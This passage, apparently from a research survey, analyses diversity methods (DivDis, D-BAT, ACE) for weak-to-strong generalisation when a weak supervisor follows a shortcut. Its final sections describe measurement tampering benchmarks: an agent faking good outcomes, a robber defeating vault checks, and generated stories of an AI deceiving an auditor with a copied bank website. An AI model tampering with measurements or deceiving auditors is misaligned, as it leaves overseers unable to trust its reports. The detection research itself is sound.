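Later tests were less favourable. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reported 67.7% for DivDis on standard Waterbirds with a different tuning procedure. Benoit and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the pretrained network. On Waterbirds without conflict examples, the second-best network they tried reached 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. They always picked the best head, so the low scores came from how the heads were trained.

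DivDis also has trouble when there are several shortcuts. Lee and colleagues tested it on images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the source label perfectly. With four heads, the best accuracy on the hardest picture was 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for a model trained for that picture. DivDis could miss an intended feature in the same way if that feature is harder to learn than several shortcuts.

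### Labels from aligned photographs only

In situation (a), where the labelled data contain no conflict examples, a biased supervisor does little damage. Its reliance on the background causes no labelling errors, because the background always agrees with the animal. Its random mistakes count equally against the animal rule and the background rule, so any error tolerance that accepts one rule also accepts the other.

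This suggests keeping the supervisor's labels only where the two features agree, and adding conflict photographs without labels. Liu and colleagues found that extra conflict photographs usually made the student of a biased supervisor less accurate, but the supervisor had labelled those photographs. In DivDis, conflict photographs help to separate the heads without the supervisor's labels.

It is hard to know which photographs are aligned. A filter that keeps every photograph whose weak label matches its background also keeps the conflict photographs that the supervisor labelled by background. In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, there are 40 of these among the 50 conflict photographs. The filter keeps them along with the 912 aligned photographs with correct labels. It removes the 38 aligned photographs with randomly wrong labels and the 10 conflict photographs with correct labels. The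 background rule fits all 952 remaining labels, so the filtered set favours it over the animal rule, which disagrees with 40 of them.

A useful filter needs information from outside the weak labels. Someone who knows where the photographs came from could take the source data from dairy farms and desert camel markets, where conflict examples hardly occur. The filter doesn't have to be perfect. If 5 of the 50 conflict photographs get past it and the supervisor mislabels 4 of them, the background rule fits 3 more weak labels than the correct rule, instead of 30 more.

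Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis in a setting where such knowledge exists. In measurement tampering detection, several measurements record the outcome of an agent's actions, and the agent may tamper with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real good outcomes from faked ones. The source data come from a trusted setting where the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit the labels equally well. The target data come from an untrusted setting where about 10% of the apparently good outcomes are fake.

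Daniels and colleagues tested two language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B, on one dataset each. On both datasets, DivDis did better than the baseline methods but worse than ACE, their own method. A method that probes for evidence of tampering did best. This is evidence that disagreeing heads can work in language models, but the trusted labels were accurate. They mention weak-to-strong generalisation only as a future application.

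### When low loss excludes the intended rule

In situation (b), most conflict examples in the labelled data carry the shortcut's label. With the original 1,000 photographs, the background rule misses 4.8% of the weak labels and the animal rule misses 7.8%. If we measure loss as the share of labels missed, any tolerance between these figures admits the background rule and excludes the animal rule. The intended rule would then not be among the heads, so even someone with perfect knowledge could not select it afterwards.

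The animal rule is always correct, so it disagrees with a weak label exactly when the supervisor is wrong. To readmit the rule, ε must be at least as large as the supervisor's error rate, and estimating that rate requires clean labels or other outside information. The rate could easily exceed 7.8%. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites reports of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels in real-world datasets.

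Semenova and colleagues define the tolerance relative to the best-fitting rule, as L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ. This looks more forgiving, because θ only has to cover the difference between the two rules. If the background rule fits best, the animal rule needs

θ ≥ (share of conflict examples) × (2s − 1) = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

But if the student can also copy the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, the lowest possible loss is zero and θ has to be 0.078 after all.

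Lee and colleagues say that DivDis will not produce diverse heads when only one function can reach a low training loss. Its objective doesn't enforce a fixed threshold, though. It adds up the penalties, so a head can fit the labels less well if that lowers the mutual information enough. Suppose each head's confidence matches its fit to the weak labels, at 95.2% for a background head and 92.2% for an animal head. Their cross-entropies are then 0.193 and 0.274. On a balanced target set, two background heads have a mutual information of 0.387, while one head of each kind has none. If we count the pair once, replacing one background head with an animal head lowers the total whenever

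λ₁ > (0.274 − 0.193) / 0.387 ≈ 0.21

Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 on Waterbirds without conflict examples. Because DivDis had only two features to use and a balanced target set, it could find the intended rule even though that rule fits the weak labels worse.

This changes if the supervisor is also influenced by a third feature, the time of day. Suppose a rule that uses only the time of day matches 940 of the 1,000 weak labels, while the animal rule matches 922. If time of day is independent of the background in the target data, a head that uses it has zero mutual information with the background head, just as the animal head does, and it fits the labels better. The second head would then learn the time of day instead of the animal. This could not happen with clean labels, because no rule fits them better than the intended one.

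Weak labels also undermine the tuning procedure. Lee and colleagues found that values of λ₁ and λ₂ that gave high accuracy on held-out source data also gave high worst-group accuracy on target data, and concluded that source labels are enough for tuning. In situation (b), a head that uses the background would score 95.2% on held-out weak labels, while a head that uses the animal would score 92.2%. Choosing the settings with the highest score would therefore favour those that leave both heads using the background.

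Two experiments come close to situation (b). Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal coordinate in their toy task, so that the correct rule had some unavoidable error on the source data and was harder to learn than the other rule. DivDis still found both rules. But this noise mainly affects points near the boundary, where a classifier is unsure anyway, whereas a supervisor that follows the background mislabels clear pictures of cows.

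The other experiment is standard Waterbirds with the roles reversed. Daniels and colleagues note that it can be seen as a case of label bias. If we treat the background as the intended feature and the bird as the shortcut, the supervisor follows the shortcut on nearly every conflict example, and the background rule disagrees with about 5% of the labels.

Daniels and colleagues measured how well a head could identify the background. It reached 63.1% with ordinary training, 72.9% with DivDis, and 92.4% with DivDis when they gave the second head correct background labels. So DivDis alone partly recovered the background despite the 5% misfit. ACE, which encourages disagreement on a chosen share of the target data, reached 90.7% without the extra labels, so some of the shortfall is specific to DivDis. It is unclear whether this result understates or overstates how well DivDis would work on our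 problem. The gap in fit was larger than in the running example (about 5 points rather than 3), but the rule to recover used the feature that ordinary networks learn easily, whereas a student of a biased supervisor has to recover the harder one.

### What a looser tolerance lets in

Raising ε to 7.8% admits the animal rule, along with every other rule that misses no more than 78 of the 1,000 labels. The background rule misses 48, so reversing its answer on any 30 of the 952 photographs where it matches the weak label produces another rule within the limit. There are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to choose those 30. A network wouldn't naturally learn most of these rules, but the labels alone give no reason to prefer the animal rule to any of them.

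Noisier labels may widen the choice of rules even when θ stays the same. Semenova and colleagues found that the average difference between the distinct sets of predictions that near-optimal models make on a dataset tends to grow with label noise. The noise they studied did not come from a shortcut. Under a biased supervisor, the extra variety could come from rules unrelated to the intended feature.

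The penalty on mutual information also does not direct the heads towards meaningful rules. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may learn to disagree by using unrelated features, as long as they still do well on the source labels. Benoit and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for two-label tasks. For 1,000 target photographs, there are 1,999 labellings that are no more accurate than guessing, and no two of them agree on more than half the photographs. A flexible network can produce any of these labellings while fitting the source data well, so diversity alone does not guarantee that the heads learn meaningful rules. DivDis also depends on pretraining to make the intended rule easy for the network to learn.

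A later method for language models relies on that kind of natural variety rather than a disagreement penalty. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attached 100 heads to a reward model, which scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them. They trained all the heads on the same preference data and added a fixed random network to each head's output to keep them different. A few labelled examples from the intended use then determine how much weight each head gets.

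On RewardBench, a test for reward models, the original 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. The heads scored 87.1% with equal weights, 88.5% when reweighted using five labels for each kind of task, and 89.7% with ten. Weights chosen using the test answers gave 93.1%, so better combinations existed than those found with a few labels. On four other datasets with shifts between training and test data, reweighting gave no improvement over equal weights, and the researchers suspect that the heads did not cover the right behaviour. They did not test labels from a supervisor that follows a shortcut. Such labels would push all 100 heads toward the shortcut, and nothing in the training would counteract this on the conflict examples.

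## D-BAT and ACE: how much disagreement to ask for

DivDis favours heads whose answers on the target data are independent, which usually suits a mix rate near 0.5. But the intended rule and the shortcut rule may disagree much more or much less often. Two similar methods make different assumptions. D-BAT trains models to disagree on every target example, while ACE trains heads to disagree on a share that the user sets. Tests of both methods used correct or nearly correct labels, so any conclusion about a biased supervisor is an inference.

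### D-BAT: disagreement on every example

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in parallel with DivDis. D-BAT trains separate models one after another. The first model, h₁, learns from the source labels in the ordinary way and usually picks up the easiest feature. The second model, h₂, learns from the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on unlabelled data from outside the source distribution. With labels 0 and 1, its loss is

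L(h₂) + α × (average of A(x) over the unlabelled examples)

A(x) = −log[ p₁(0|x) p₂(1|x) + p₁(1|x) p₂(0|x) ]

Here p₁(0|x) is the probability that h₁ assigns to label 0 for example x. The bracketed term is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. When both models confidently predict the same label, this term is close to zero and the penalty is very large.

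The penalty comes from a worst-case argument. No one can measure h₁'s error on unlabelled data, but it can be bounded if some rule is correct on those data and also fits the source labels as well as any rule can. The error is then at most h₁'s disagreement with the best-fitting rule that differs from it most, and D-BAT trains h₂ to approximate that rule. If the supervisor labels most conflict examples by the shortcut, the argument no longer applies, because the intended rule is not among the best-fitting ones.

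Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT can find a second feature in a simple case where colour and shape both predict every source label, h₁ uses only colour, and the two features conflict on every unlabelled example. The best h₂ then uses only shape.

They tested the method on synthetic images in which the shortcut predicted every source label, and on natural images. The table gives test accuracy in percent when the unlabelled data came from the test distribution. For each pair of models, they report the one with the higher accuracy on labelled validation data.

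| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with colour as the shortcut | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Clothing, with an attached digit as the shortcut | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Vehicles, with an attached digit as the shortcut | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer detection across hospitals) | 80.3 | 93.1 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in several image styles) | 50.4 | 51.1 |

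The unlabelled images did not have to show the classes in the task. D-BAT still reached 89.0% on the clothing task when they showed other kinds of clothing, but only 58.0% on the vehicle task when they showed animals and other objects.

The method needs careful tuning, as the best value of α ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁶, depending on the dataset. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that a large network can learn to tell the unlabelled images from the source images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones, so that it disagrees with h₁ without learning a new feature. When the unlabelled data resemble the source data, a strong penalty can also make h₂ misclassify examples that h₁ gets right.

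Any such penalty is also only a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that a related loss, disagreement cross-entropy, is inconsistent, meaning minimising it need not maximise disagreement.

### ACE: disagreement on a chosen share

In ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), by Daniels and colleagues, the user states how much disagreement to expect as a lower bound r̄ on the mix rate. Both heads fit the source labels as usual. On the target data, ACE finds the examples where the heads are already closest to disagreeing and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them. It ignores the remaining target examples.

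With two heads there are two ways to disagree. Let T₀₁ be the k target examples with the highest value of p₁(0|x) p₂(1|x), the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1. Let T₁₀ be the k examples with the highest probability of the reverse. If there are N target examples and both kinds of disagreement are equally common, k is N r̄/2, rounded down. The target loss is

(1/k) Σ over T₀₁ of [ −log p₁(0|x) − log p₂(1|x) ] + (1/k) Σ over T₁₀ of [ −log p₁(1|x) − log p₂(0|x) ]

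The full objective adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the heads' ordinary loss on the source labels. The method reselects the examples in every batch, and r̄ usually rises gradually from zero during training. If one kind of disagreement is likely to be more common, the user can rank both kinds in a single list instead of reserving half the places for each.

Suppose 1,000 new, unlabelled photographs have the same mix as the running example, so the mix rate is 5%. Half show cows, and the conflict photographs are 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. The labels are 0 for camel and 1 for cow. With r̄ = 0.05, each set has room for 25 photographs. If head 1 leans slightly towards the background and head 2 slightly towards the animal, cows on sand should rise to the top of one list and camels on grass to the top of the other. Training then strengthens the difference between the heads.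 The heads must differ somewhat at the start for this to work, and ACE relies on the fact that separately initialised heads usually do.

Both heads can train at the same time because the loss treats the selected answers as fixed labels. Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable for D-BAT, so they train the models in sequence. According to Daniels and colleagues, sequential training does badly when neither feature is much easier than the other. The first model may then mix the two features, leaving the second without a single-feature rule to disagree with.

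### Which pair of rules gets the lowest penalty

A loss should at least not penalise the correct answer. Daniels and colleagues formalise this as proper scoring, which requires the loss to be at its lowest possible value for the pair of true rules, here the animal rule and the background rule. They prove when each method's loss is proper, assuming both rules fit the source labels perfectly.

D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, when the two rules are opposed on every target example. The DivDis loss is proper only when the rules are independent on the target data. If P₁(0) is the share of target examples that the first rule labels 0, and so on, that happens at the mix rate

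r* = P₁(0) P₂(1) + P₁(1) P₂(0)

The mix rate at which the two rules are independent is 0.5 when both labels are equally common under both rules, but can be quite different otherwise. In the CelebA data that Daniels and colleagues used, with hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the shortcut, it was about 0.75. The ACE loss is proper whenever the true rate of each kind of disagreement is at least its lower bound.

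Benoit and colleagues show that D-BAT and DivDis can each fail in a toy task, depending on the mix rate. The task has four quadrants, with one coordinate as the intended feature and the other as the shortcut. They fix the first model to the shortcut and derive the second. At a mix rate of 0.5, D-BAT's second model is the exact opposite of the shortcut rule, even though this gets every source label wrong. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the correct rule, but a sequential version of DivDis finds a diagonal boundary halfway between the shortcut and the correct rule.

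The running example, with a mix rate of 5%, is far from what either method assumes. Suppose the animal head and the background head are each 99% confident in their answers. The table compares the penalty for this pair with the lowest penalty that any pair of equally confident heads could get. The scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Penalty on the target photographs | Animal rule and background rule | Lowest possible |
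|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 3.73 | 0.02 |
| DivDis (mutual information) | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| ACE with r̄ = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE with r̄ = 0.10 | 4.64 | 0.04 |

D-BAT's penalty would be lowest for heads that disagree on all 1,000 photographs, and the DivDis penalty would be lowest for heads that disagree on 500. Heads that disagree only on the 50 conflict photographs, as intended, minimize ACE's penalty if r̄ is 0.05 or less. At r̄ = 0.10, the penalty encourages disagreement on 100 photographs. The other 50 would have to be aligned photographs, where one of the heads would have to give a wrong answer. Even a setting as low as 0.10 is therefore too high for target data like these.

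### What a biased supervisor changes

The proofs assume that both rules fit the source labels perfectly. With our supervisor, the animal rule fits the weak labels worse than the background rule, so it has to reduce a method's penalty by enough to offset the worse fit.

For D-BAT, we can calculate when that helps. Let h₁ follow the background, and let h₂ be the background rule, its exact opposite or the animal rule. With 99% confidence throughout and a mix rate of 5%, the animal rule has the lowest total loss only if α is between about 0.71 and 1.08. Below that range h₂ copies the background rule, and above it h₂ reverses it. If half the target photographs are aligned and half conflict, the range widens to between about 0.07 and 2.06. The exact limits depend on the assumed confidence, but both ranges would exclude the α of 10⁻⁴ that Pagliardini and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, where nearly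 all the labels were correct.

ACE has a different problem at low mix rates. The supervisor's answers differ from the background rule on 48 of the 1,000 photographs, because it gets 38 aligned ones wrong for no clear reason and 10 conflict ones right. A head that copied the supervisor, including its mistakes, would fit the weak labels perfectly. It would also disagree with a background head often enough to satisfy any bound up to 4.8%, provided that both kinds of disagreement were common enough. ACE's objective would then favour copying the supervisor over learning about animals. The main protection is that the 38 scattered mistakes may be hard to predict on new photographs.

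More conflict photographs in the target data would help too. If half the target photographs were conflict examples and the supervisor's behavior stayed the same, a copy of the supervisor would differ from the background rule on only 12% of them, so a bound of 0.5 would rule out the copy. But like the DivDis penalty, that bound would not rule out a head that uses the time of day.

### Tests at different mix rates

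Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets in which the shortcut predicted every source label. These were a toy grid, two sets of joined images (digits with clothing and digits with vehicles), and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without conflict examples in the source data. They tested target mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and ran ACE with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They ran each configuration three times and measured the gain over ordinary training in accuracy on the intended feature and the shortcut together.

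The results mostly followed the theory. At a mix rate of 0.1, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best. At mix rates of 0.5 and above, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best, but it did poorly when the mix rate was below its bound. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at all mix rates, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets where the two features are about equally easy.

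ACE 0.1 got worse as the mix rate rose, although its bound held at every mix rate in the test. A proper loss guarantees only that the correct pair of heads has the lowest loss, and other pairs may tie with it. If the true rules disagree on half of the examples and ACE requires disagreement on a tenth, the heads can reach the lowest loss while remaining wrong on many of the other examples. Ordinary training is an extreme case, because its loss is also proper, since both rules fit the source labels, but gives the heads no reason to differ. A cautious bound can therefore worsen results, so the user needs a fairly good estimate of the mix rate.

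Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the mix rate from the loss on held-out data. The user runs ACE with a range of bounds and picks the highest one that does not make this loss much worse. The signal was very strong on the synthetic images and moderately strong on the real ones. They call their cutoff for "much worse" ad hoc, since they chose it using the true mix rates and test results. The search also takes many training runs.

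They also question whether held-out source labels are enough for tuning, which Lee and colleagues had concluded for DivDis. Across their runs, source loss was roughly uncorrelated with test error for DivDis. For ACE, lower source loss tended to go with higher test error. The total loss on source and target data predicted ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. With a biased supervisor, however, the source part of that total would reward agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, and no one has tested whether the correlation would still hold.

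All of these scores depend on correct labels after training, because Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to decide which head represented which feature. The scores therefore measure whether a head had learned the intended rule, not whether a person without clean labels could have identified that head.

### Waterbirds with conflict examples in the source data

Daniels and colleagues trained each method on standard Waterbirds, an example of situation (c), first with the bird labels alone and then with correct background labels for the second head. The table gives percent accuracy on the bird task, with standard deviations for the worst group.

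| Method | Average | Worst group | Worst group, second head trained on background labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |

The mix rate in the target data is 0.5, which matches the assumption in DivDis and the bound in ACE 0.5. These are the two methods that clearly beat ordinary training, and their worst-group accuracies are too close to rank, given the variation between runs. The bound in ACE 0.1 is valid but loose, and that method barely improved on ordinary training.

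D-BAT's result depends partly on tuning. Daniels and colleagues set its penalty weight without labelled target data and arrived at 0.15 on Waterbirds. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation data and found a weight 1,500 times smaller, with which D-BAT slightly outperformed ordinary training. The method can evidently be useful on this dataset, but someone with only weak labels would have trouble finding a weight that works.

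Correct background labels raised D-BAT's worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%, probably because they gave it a cleaner background rule to disagree with. The same approach might make a supervisor's bias easier to counter if the user knows what the shortcut is and can label it. Background labels are often easier to get than labels for the intended feature, but they don't correct the wrong animal labels.

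### Unlabelled data and the choice of network

Benoit and colleagues found the same dependence on the mix rate in separate experiments. On images that join a digit to a vehicle, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from a method's preferred mix rate. Tuning the penalty weight for each mix rate did not remove the pattern, and neither did training more models. On CelebA the effect was much smaller:

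| Method | Mix rate 1.0 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

The large drop occurs when the unlabelled data contain no conflict examples, and a mix rate of 5% is close to that case. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on D-BAT with a method that needs no separate unlabelled data. With a biased supervisor, however, most conflict examples in the labelled data would still have wrong labels.

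Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to the bound and heads that disagree on unrelated features as basic limitations of ACE. For the latter, they suggest penalising differences between the network's representations of source and target data. Benoit and colleagues provide some evidence that such irrelevant rules can be easy for a network to learn. They trained D-BAT and DivDis on Waterbirds without pretraining, then checked how consistently new networks learned the resulting rules. Two networks trained from different starting points on the same rule agreed on 89% of held-out images for D-BAT's rules and 91% for those of DivDis, compared with 84% for the correct labels and 55% for random ones. Yet the rules had worst-group accuracies of only 25.3% for D-BAT and 28.9% for DivDis.

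It is also hard to predict which pretrained network will work. No network was best on both of the datasets that Benoit and colleagues used for this comparison. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, was a poor guide, and the network with the highest accuracy did badly with both methods on both datasets. A student that is strong by this measure may therefore be a poor choice for finding a second rule.

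The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues constructed a task with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network prefers and one that ResNet-18, a convolutional network, prefers. Both shortcuts matched every source label. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images, each of which contradicted one shortcut completely and was uncorrelated with the other:

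| Shortcut that the unlabelled images contradict | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The one ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT worked only when the unlabelled images contradicted the rule its first model had learned. This matters when the supervisor and the student are different kinds of model. Someone might collect photographs to counter the supervisor's known reliance on the background, while the student's first model has learned another feature that fits the same labels. In situation (a), where the labelled data contain no conflict examples, the weak labels do not prevent this. The person collecting the photographs would need to find out which shortcut the student tends to learn, as well as which one the supervisor uses.

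## Penalizing agreement with the supervisor itself

D-BAT and ACE train both members of the disagreeing pair, so the student may learn to avoid a shortcut other than the one its supervisor uses. Making the weak supervisor one member of the pair removes this mismatch. The supervisor stays fixed while training penalizes the student for agreeing with it on unlabelled data.

The second step of D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues, already has this form. If the weak supervisor w takes the place of D-BAT's first model, the student f minimizes

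average over trusted examples of −log p_f(y|x) + α × average over the other examples of −log[ 1 − p_f(w(x)|x) ]

Here w(x) is the supervisor's label for example x, and p_f(w(x)|x) is the probability the student gives that label. The trusted examples are those whose labels y we have good reason to believe are correct. They may have clean labels, or weak labels from a setting where the supervisor is reliable, such as the aligned photographs from dairy farms and desert camel markets. If the first term used the weak labels on every photograph, it would reward agreement with the supervisor while the second term penalized it.

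With only two labels, 1 − p_f(w(x)|x) is the student's probability for the label the supervisor did not give, so the penalty amounts to training the student on reversed weak labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes reducing imitation of the supervisor as a general theme in improving weak-to-strong results, but reversing every label from a mostly accurate supervisor goes too far, because it makes most of the labels wrong.

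### How often a good student disagrees

In the running example, the supervisor is wrong on 78 of 1,000 photographs. A perfect student disagrees with it on exactly those 78, or 7.8%. Suppose a student disagrees on D photographs, and a of these are supervisor mistakes. With two labels, the student is right on those a photographs and wrong on the other D − a. It also repeats the 78 − a mistakes on which it agrees with the supervisor, so

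student's errors = 78 + D − 2a

| Student | Disagreements (D) | Disagreements on supervisor mistakes (a) | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the supervisor | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Background rule | 48 | 38 | 50 |
| Animal rule | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Copy of the supervisor with 78 random answers reversed | 78 | about 6 | about 144 |
| Any student that disagrees on half the photographs | 500 | at most 78 | at least 422 |
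| Exact opposite of the supervisor | 1,000 | 78 | 922 |

A penalty that forces 50% disagreement would make the student wrong on at least 422 photographs, however good its features are. Even a student that disagrees on 78 photographs, the right number, can make anywhere from 0 to 156 errors. It beats its supervisor only if more than half of its disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes. If it disagreed at random, only 7.8% of its disagreements would fall on those mistakes on average.

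The fourth row is a small-scale example of a known theoretical objection. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on a contest for ways to make a model report what it has learned is true instead of what a person would believe. One group of entries rewarded models whose answers varied more, because a model that only imitates a person gives the same answer whenever the evidence looks the same to that person. The counterexample was a model that picks at random among the possibilities consistent with that evidence. Other entries penalized models that were useful for predicting human judgments, and the counterexample was a model that imitates the person in a disguised form. These are worst-case arguments, and a real network may not learn such solutions, but an agreement penalty does not rule them out.

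### Which way the penalty pushes

The second row of the table is a problem too. A student that follows the background still disagrees with the supervisor on 48 photographs. Disagreeing with a biased supervisor is therefore not the same as avoiding its shortcut. The penalty does favour the animal rule here, but only because that rule disagrees more often. If the shortcut-following rate is s, then

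disagreements of the animal rule − disagreements of the background rule = 50(2s − 1)

The background rule also fits the weak labels better by this margin, so an agreement penalty pushes the student in the opposite direction from plain fine-tuning. The penalty helps in situation (b), where s is above one half, and hurts in situation (c), where s is below one half.

We can see this by working out the best student for the objective above. Suppose the trusted examples are aligned photographs with correct labels, and the penalty applies to the original 1,000. The student can recognise both animal and background, but can't tell a trusted photograph from any other with the same two features. On aligned photographs, the probability that it gives to the correct label is then

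(1 + 0.038α) / (1 + 0.95α)

This stays above one half as long as α is below about 1.14. No trusted photograph shows a conflict, so the student learns only from the penalty on conflict photographs. There, the correct label gets probability s. With s = 0.8 and a small α, the student answers every photograph correctly. With s = 0.2, it gets every conflict photograph wrong, although its supervisor gets 80% of them right.

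The method thus depends on knowing that the supervisor is usually wrong on conflict examples. A person cannot learn this from the weak labels, but can learn it from a few clean labels if someone knows what the shortcut is. If s is 0.8 and a person checks 15 randomly chosen conflict photographs, there is a more than 99% chance that most of the supervisor's labels for them will follow the background.

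The calculation also assumes that the student treats trusted and other photographs alike. If the student learned to tell them apart, as a large network can in D-BAT, it could fit the trusted labels perfectly and give the opposite of the supervisor's answer on all the other photographs.

### Choosing where to disagree

A safer penalty would apply only where the supervisor is likely to be wrong. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) takes this approach with a biased model in place of a weak supervisor. In its example, a model relies on the presence of a chest drain instead of recognising the signs of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A second model learns to agree with the first model's right decisions and disagree with its wrong ones. The paper proves that if the first model depends only on the drain, the second will depend only on the signs of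 disease.

One of the main challenges the paper identifies is knowing when the biased model is wrong. Correct training labels would help, because they differ from the biased model's answers wherever it is wrong. But when the biased model also produced the labels, comparing its answers with them reveals no mistakes.

ACE's selection rule could also limit the penalty. It would train the student to disagree with the supervisor only on a chosen number of untrusted photographs, those where the student already gives the supervisor's label the lowest probability. The user would need to estimate the supervisor's error rate to set that number. Above 78 in 1,000, the penalty would force even a perfect student to make errors. At 48 in 1,000 or below, a student using the background rule would satisfy the penalty as well as one using the animal rule. The useful range is only 3 percentage points wide,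 and its lower end depends on how many scattered mistakes the supervisor makes.

Estimating an error rate that precisely takes a fair number of clean labels. A random sample of 300 would give a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way. It would also contain about 15 correctly labeled conflict photographs, which could be used directly to train the student. The penalty is therefore more attractive when the error rate is known from another source, or when the supervisor's mistakes have a structure that makes them easier to find.

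### Measurement tampering detection

The closest experiment tests ACE and DivDis on measurement tampering detection, the task of telling real good outcomes from faked ones. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the datasets. Each example describes a series of actions and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted set, which contains simple cases, but can be wrong in the untrusted set, which is broader and harder.

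When all measurements are positive, an example is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad. The detector must separate the two without seeing the true outcomes of untrusted examples.

In our terms, the measurements are the weak supervisor, and "all measurements are positive" is the shortcut. The trusted set has no conflict examples, as in situation (a). The supervisor always follows the shortcut on fake positives.

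Daniels and colleagues used two of the four datasets. In "Diamond in a vault", each example is a short Python program with a list, called a vault, that initially contains a diamond object. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the vault, and three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock left in the vault passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks. The detector started from CodeGen-350M, a language model for code.

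The "Generated stories" dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must make a certain profit by a deadline. In each story, an auditor visits the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 also judged what each check would find and whether the AI really made the money. The detector for this dataset started from Pythia-1B.

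Neither test used a fixed supervisor. ACE trained two heads, one meant to represent the true outcome and the other meant to represent the measurements. Daniels and colleagues used only the trusted labels and ignored the measurements on untrusted examples. A version with a fixed supervisor would replace ACE's second head with those measurements.

### Disagreement in one direction

Only one of ACE's two kinds of disagreement makes sense here, because an AI has no reason to fake a good result when the outcome is already good. Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only the examples most likely to be bad according to the first head and good according to the second. With 0 for a bad outcome and 1 for a good one, the loss on the k selected untrusted examples is

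(1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(0|x) − log p₂(1|x) ]

This should also settle, without clean labels, which head to use: the one that answers "bad" where the two differ.

Daniels and colleagues set the bound to 0.1, so that k was 10% of the untrusted examples. This matched the data well. In the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues had made exactly 10% of the untrusted training examples fake positives. Another 40% were real positives, so one in five of the outcomes that looked good was fake. In the stories, fake positives made up 13% of all training examples. The experiment therefore shows how ACE performs with a nearly correct estimate of the supervisor's error rate, but not how much a wrong estimate would hurt its performance.

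The metric was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the diamond dataset, ACE came within 1% AUROC of the best method. On the stories it was further behind, though it did much better than two simple baselines, one that learned from the trusted set alone and one that predicted the measurements. ACE's lead over DivDis was larger on the stories than on the diamonds.

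Roger and colleagues' probe for evidence of tamper, the best method on both datasets, relies on tampering sometimes failing, which leaves some measurements positive and others negative. The method trains a model to predict the measurements, then trains a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish these inconsistent examples from examples in the trusted set. If successful and failed tampering look similar inside the model, the classifier will detect both. In the diamond dataset, 15% of the untrusted training examples have inconsistent measurements, so the classifier has plenty to learn from.

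In the runs by Daniels and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original study. They suspect that small differences in how the measurement predictors were trained caused these gaps, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. Still, the gaps are larger than the one between ACE and the probe on the diamonds, so ACE's near tie there may not recur in another set of runs.

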